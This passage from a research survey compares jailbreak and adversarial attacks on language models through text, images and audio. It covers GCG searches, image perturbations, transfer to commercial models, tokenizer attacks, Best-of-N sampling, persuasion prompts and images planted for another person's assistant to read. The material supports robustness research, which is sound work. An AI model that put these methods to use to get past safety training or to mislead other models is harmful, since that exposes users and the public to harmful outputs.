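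Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a model that is good at repeating will output any string it is told to repeat. The attack then needs about one input token per output token, plus the instruction, so token resistance is close to 1. Pythia-70M, with random tokens between the attack and the target, was poorly suited to this kind of copying. In a model that copies reliably, tokens would control far more output per bit than activations, so the near-match that Fort found may not extend to larger models.

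### Exact wording and kinds of answer

Attackers seldom need to control a model's exact wording, because someone who dictates every token of a dangerous recipe must already know the recipe. Dictating tokens can also damage the model's other abilities. When Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector before ordinary test questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 62% to about 41%, even though the model still received the full question.

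*Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines control as reaching a meaning, which any sentence in a class can express. This takes far fewer bits than forcing exact wording, which for a 100-token answer takes about 1,560 bits, or 830 input tokens at a resistance of 8.3. If a model refuses a request but would comply in one of a million random samples, selecting compliance takes only about 20 bits, or 11 input tokens. This is a rough extrapolation from one small model, but it shows why a short prompt may be enough to change the kind of answer a model gives even when it could never determine the exact wording.

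Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, cite earlier work in which a single direction in activation space was enough to switch a chat model's refusals on or off. They then prove that activations altered in this way almost surely do not match those produced by any prompt. Prompts form a countable set, so their activations occupy only countably many points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one almost never lands exactly on another. Changing a model's behavior through its activations therefore doesn't prove that a prompt can do the same. But the theorem only concerns exact matches, and a prompt might produce the same answer through different activations.

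Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied attacks that need to change only one bit of output, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether an email is spam. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes to answer such questions, then used GCG to find ten added tokens that would flip the answer. Ten Pythia tokens hold 156 bits, so at the resistance Fort measured, a single token should be enough. Yet the attack's success rate on film reviews fell from nearly 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest (12 billion parameters).

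Size alone did not reliably protect the models. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. The attack success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, which suggests that the search limited attacks more than the number of bits available did. Adversarial training increased the computation needed for an attack, but when the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues expect that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

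## Attack cost in systems that accept images, audio and text

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker can change each value by up to eight levels in either direction, each has 17 possible settings, or about 4.1 bits, which makes about 615,000 bits for the whole image. Twenty text tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 make about 340 bits. By this count, the attacker can choose about 1,800 times as many bits in the image as in the text.

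The count greatly overstates how much an attacker can control. Nearly all possible changes leave a network's answer the same, which is why random noise is a weak attack. The pixels also pass through an encoder, which may discard much of their detail. Attackers also rarely need many bits. A rough estimate from Fort's experiments is that about 20 bits might be enough to turn a refusal into compliance, and even a short prompt can hold that many. If both channels have more bits than an attacker needs, the difficulty of an attack depends mainly on the search for a working input and the access that the search requires. For closed models, it also depends on whether an input made on one model works on another.

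### Images and text on the same open models

Most comparisons of the input channels use jailbreaks, inputs that make a chatbot give answers its safety training should prevent. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two methods of searching for text, up to 30 tokens long, that would make the open chatbot Vicuna produce a toxic phrase. One method succeeded 6–8% of the time and the other at most 1%.

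Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems that connect an image encoder to a language model, two of them built on Vicuna. Their image attacks succeeded every time and needed at most 500 gradient steps. The average ℓ2 change ranged from 0.86 to 3.91 across the systems. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is about half a brightness level to two and a half levels per value in a 224×224 image.

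The text attacks may have done poorly because they missed text that would have worked. To test this, Carlini and colleagues built cases with known solutions on GPT-2, a small older language model. For each case, they tried up to a million token sequences to find one that produced a very unlikely output. The better search method then found a solution in only 11% of cases when allowed as many tokens as the known solution, and in 31% when allowed ten times as many. They conjectured that a stronger search would also break chatbots through text.

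Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made a closer comparison on MiniGPT-4, one of the same systems. An image takes up 32 positions in this model's input, so they let the text attack choose 32 tokens and gave both attacks the same objective. Both ran for 5,000 steps, but the text search took about 12 times as much computation. These are the shares of harmful responses, in percent:

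| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Attacked image, ℓ∞ budget 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Attacked image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
| 32 attacked text tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 |

People judged the responses in the first four columns, which came from 40 harmful instructions. An automatic classifier scored the last column, which covers 1,225 prompts.

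The unlimited image beat the text on every measure. The limited image had mixed results against the text, even though it gave the attacker over 1,500 times as many bits. It did far better on violence, where the text attack made the model less compliant than no attack at all, but worse on disinformation and about the same on toxic continuations. Qi and colleagues caution that better text search could narrow the gap.

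In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, a better search method for text. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that text made with GCG on 7-billion-parameter models also worked on the largest commercial models, including GPT-4. This confirmed the conjecture by Carlini and colleagues that text had looked safe because the search methods were poor.

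Text searches still required more computation than direct attacks on a model's internal values. Schwinn and colleagues changed the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat directly, without limiting the size of the change, and made the model begin a compliant answer to every harmful request in a standard test set. Their attack was several orders of magnitude faster than the text searches of the time.

### Whether an image works on another model

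An attacker without a closed model's weights can use such a low-compute image attack only if an image made on an open model also works on the closed one.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether images optimised to jailbreak one model also work on others, using more than 40 open models that take an image and text and answer in text. An optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made on within 500 gradient steps, whether or not that model had received safety training. One image could jailbreak eight models at once in about the same number of steps. But the images had almost no effect on models they were not optimised on, including those with the same image encoder or the same language model.

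Adversarial images transferred only between models that were near-copies of each other. In one test, several models started from identical weights, and some were then trained on additional data. An image made on the model without the additional data raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. Longer training also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, a model scored about 40% under attack and about 30% without it. An attacker with eight close relatives of the target model could usually get near the maximum score, but few attackers have that many for a commercial model.

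Qi and colleagues had found more transfer among three open models. An image made to attack MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% in a model built on the same language model, and from 9.2% to 17.9% in one built on Llama 2. However, they reported the result for the strongest of several images for each pair of models, and a toxic continuation is easier to obtain than a useful answer to a harmful request.

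Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a geometric explanation for why images fail to transfer when text often does. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its vector of activations and w a list of weights. A second network computes exactly the same function, but its activations are a rotated copy of the first network's. Any change to the input x then affects both networks equally. A change δ to the activations doesn't. It shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation.

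If Q is random and δ is the best ℓ2 attack on the first network, the effect on the second is on average only about

√(2/(πH))

times as large, where H is the number of activation dimensions. For H = 4,096 this is 1.2%, and half the time the effect has the wrong sign. The cause is concentration of measure on the sphere, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. More dimensions give an attacker more control over the activations of one model, but they make the same attack less likely to work on the next.

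Gupta and colleagues argue that an image is more like a change to a language model's activations than ordinary input, because the model learned from text and receives the image as vectors from an adapter. They made text attacks on pairs of models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, and tested them on 14 others. Success rates on these unseen models ranged from 0% to 100%, and were often highest when the language model was the same as in the attacked pair. Image attacks had failed to transfer within this family, so the comparison between text and image attacks is unusually well matched.

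This explanation is limited because image attacks change pixels, which every model receives in the same form, and real encoders are not random rotations of one another. Encoders trained on similar images may represent them similarly, and Gupta and colleagues found that image jailbreaks do transfer between models whose representations are closely aligned.

Adversarial text and images do not always transfer well to commercial models. In *Align is not Enough* (2025), text made on a small open model jailbroke GPT-4o 4% of the time, and images made on the same model did so 1% of the time. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a single image optimised to work with many requests, which jailbroke some models up to 93% of the time. The paper also reports that attacks optimised against several models together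 transferred to model designs not used in the optimisation.

### Images that commercial models misdescribe

The largest recent gains are in attacks with a different goal, making a model describe one picture as if it were another. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made the images using three public versions of CLIP, without querying the target models. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the images misled ten commercial models 77.1% of the time on average. The rates were 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. An attack published in 2025 averaged 36.2% with the same three encoders, so a low transfer rate can be due to a weak attack rather than a robust model.

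The budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one for small colour images. On the six models for which Nie and colleagues varied it, success fell as the budget shrank:

| ℓ∞ budget | Average success on six commercial models |
|---|---|
| 16/255 | 81.4% |
| 12/255 | 67.3% |
| 8/255 | 47.7% |

The attack needed little computation, taking about four minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card. A faster version took 86 seconds and still succeeded 71.7% of the time. A black-box attacker who estimated the gradient one value at a time would need about 150,000 queries per step on a 224×224 image.

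An automatic judge counted an attack as successful when the model's description of the altered picture was similar enough to its description of the target picture. Such an attack can do harm even though it is not a jailbreak. When Nie and colleagues asked models to flag unsafe pictures, the attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives further examples from the ordinary browser versions of commercial systems, including an altered picture of a panda that models from three companies described as a dog.

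These results are compatible with the failures Schaeffer and colleagues reported. To change what a model recognizes in an image, an attacker only has to fool its image encoder. Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of public encoders represent images much as the encoders of two open target models do. A jailbreak also has to change how the language model responds to a request, and the vectors that do this seem to be specific to each model.

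### Encoders and discrete image tokens

An attacker may not need access to the whole model. The image attacks in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) required only the vision encoder, which is often public, and got past the safety training of several systems whose language models the attacker could not inspect.

Some newer systems turn each image into discrete tokens, which might seem to remove the advantage that continuous inputs give an attacker. An encoder converts the image into a series of vectors. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook, and passes only the entries' numbers to the rest of the system. One version of TiTok uses 128 tokens per image. With a codebook of 4,096 entries, they would carry 1,536 bits, about as many as 90 text tokens.

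Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that this step gives almost no protection. They tested a classifier built on TiTok and another built on UniTok, a tokenizer that also learned from captioned images. The table shows accuracy in percent under ℓ∞ attacks:

| System and dataset | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
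| TiTok, Imagenette (10 classes) | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, Imagenette | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rounding helped in the theoretical example of Schmidt and colleagues because it was applied before any other processing and erased small changes to the input values. These tokenizers round only after a deep network, which can turn a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the vectors. An attacker can therefore target the network so that its vectors are rounded to different codebook entries.

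Attacks on the TiTok systems changed about 125 of the 128 tokens even when they failed to change the answer. An attacker who had to pick those tokens one at a time would have to search an enormous number of combinations, but one who uses a gradient through the encoder can change nearly all of them together. This is strong evidence that the difficulty of an attack depends on whether the attacker's own input is continuous, not on whether the language model receives tokens.

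The attacker also needs access to only a small part of the system. Bhagwatkar and colleagues made a system caption one picture as another using only its tokenizer, although the language model was 10 to 100 times larger than the tokenizer. A defender can also make a system more robust by training only part of the tokenizer. Adversarial training of UniTok's encoder alone raised average accuracy under attacks of size 4/255 from zero to 51.5% over three classification datasets, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.1% to 72.8%. Putting this encoder into a system that answers questions about pictures raised the system's accuracy under attack from 6.4% to 40.0%, with no change to the language model.

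### Audio

Audio inputs also have many dimensions. At 16,000 values per second, 9.4 seconds of speech contains about as many values as a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528. An attacker with access to the weights can follow the gradient through an audio encoder just as through an image encoder.

*Con Instruction* (2025) reports success rates above 75% on two test sets for non-text jailbreaks of open audio-language models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes high success rates for spoken harmful requests, and even higher rates when the speakers used other languages and accents. Both attribute such results to safety training that focuses on text. If they are right, these rates reflect gaps in training more than the effect of high input dimension.

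*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) points out that computing a new change for every recording would be impractical on a large scale. Researchers therefore look for one change that works on many recordings, so that they don't have to repeat the search for each one. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) seeks such a change using only the audio encoder, and tests it on new speakers and accents. It also includes one-second commands, because a short clip has fewer values for the attacker to change.

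### The same requests by text, image and audio

Attackers without any weights can simply keep trying. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent random variations of 159 harmful requests to commercial models until one succeeded. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request by text and 7,200 by image or audio:

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
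| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The audio result for GPT-4o comes from its separate real-time voice version. The difference in the number of attempts explains little of the gap between text and images, since the attack success rate with text on GPT-4o was still 87% after 7,200 attempts. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as a real attacker could.

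Text attacks worked better than image attacks on every model that Hughes and colleagues tested with both. For GPT-4o, 100 text attempts per request were enough for a 50% success rate and cost $9. The images showed the request as written text, without the optimised changes to continuous pixel values that a gradient attack makes. They tried many other audio attacks and found few that worked.

More attempts kept helping. The success rate after N attempts approximately followed

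−ln(success rate) = a · N^(−b),

with constants a and b that depend on the model and channel. Using only the first 1,000 text attempts, Hughes and colleagues could predict the success rate after 10,000 to within about 4.4 percentage points on average. Any figure for a deployed model therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it.

In tests run between October 2025 and January 2026, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, compared channels with a single attempt per prompt. Experienced testers had written 363 harmful scenarios in two versions, one with text alone and one with text and an image. The researchers sent both versions to four models through the developers' official interfaces, with whatever safeguards these applied. The table shows success rates for the English prompts, next to those that earlier models from the same companies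 had on the same prompts:

| Model | Text only | Text and image | Predecessor, text only | Predecessor, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 45.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 63.6% | 61.2% |

Across all four models, including a Spanish version of the test, text-only attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time and attacks combining text with an image succeeded 24.4% of the time. Success depended far more on the model than on whether the attack included an image. For the Claude, GPT and Qwen models, the gap between the two types of attack nearly closed from one generation to the next, though the direction varied. GPT-5 resisted text-only attacks better than its predecessor but was more vulnerable to those with images.

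Raters scored harm from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a success, so many successes may have been mild. The rates are also not comparable with those of Hughes and colleagues, who allowed thousands of attempts and counted a response as a success only if it contained information relevant to the request.

Developers respond to attacks on particular channels. According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI cited their work in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model to accept images. OpenAI had confirmed similar threats in private tests and added protections before release.

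### Persuasion in plain language

The testers' prompts used ordinary-language techniques such as role play and persuasion, which require no graphics card or access to weights or gradients. An optimised image often fails on models other than the one it was made on. The prompts avoid this problem because their effect depends on meaning, which different models process in much the same way. The same set of prompts worked to some degree on all four models.

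*PolyJailbreak* (2025) gives some support to the view that an attack's success depends mostly on the text. Its ablation on eight models started from plain harmful requests and optimised the text, the image or both. Optimising the text alone improved the success rate by 49.67% on average. Optimising both gave the highest success rate, so changing the image also helped.

Despite its far lower dimension, text is therefore probably the cheaper channel for someone who wants a harmful answer from a commercial chatbot, but the evidence is indirect. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues did not optimise any pixels, so the near-equal rates in their test don't show how much a gradient attack could add. Plain-language attacks also require skilled labour, which 26 experienced testers supplied in this case, and none of these works compares the cost of that labour with the cost of computation.

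Text may also lose its advantage for attackers as safety training improves. In *Con Instruction*, one kind of text attack succeeded 36.6% of the time on a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and 21.2% on one with 13 billion, while the larger models were more vulnerable to attacks through other channels. Training that concentrates on text would make images and audio relatively easier to attack.

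An attacker who has a model's weights has little need for images. They can change the activations directly, as Schwinn and colleagues did, without going through an encoder or restricting the size of the change. Limits on perturbation size hardly matter to such an attacker, or to any user trying to misuse a chatbot, because the input doesn't have to convince anyone else.

The budget matters when the attacker and the user are different people. Carlini and colleagues describe a third party who plants material, such as a file or an email, for someone else's assistant to read. The user might notice a persuasive paragraph but miss a faint change to a photograph. Nie and colleagues show that such a change can take four minutes of computation and no queries, at least when the goal is to make the assistant misreport what is in the picture.
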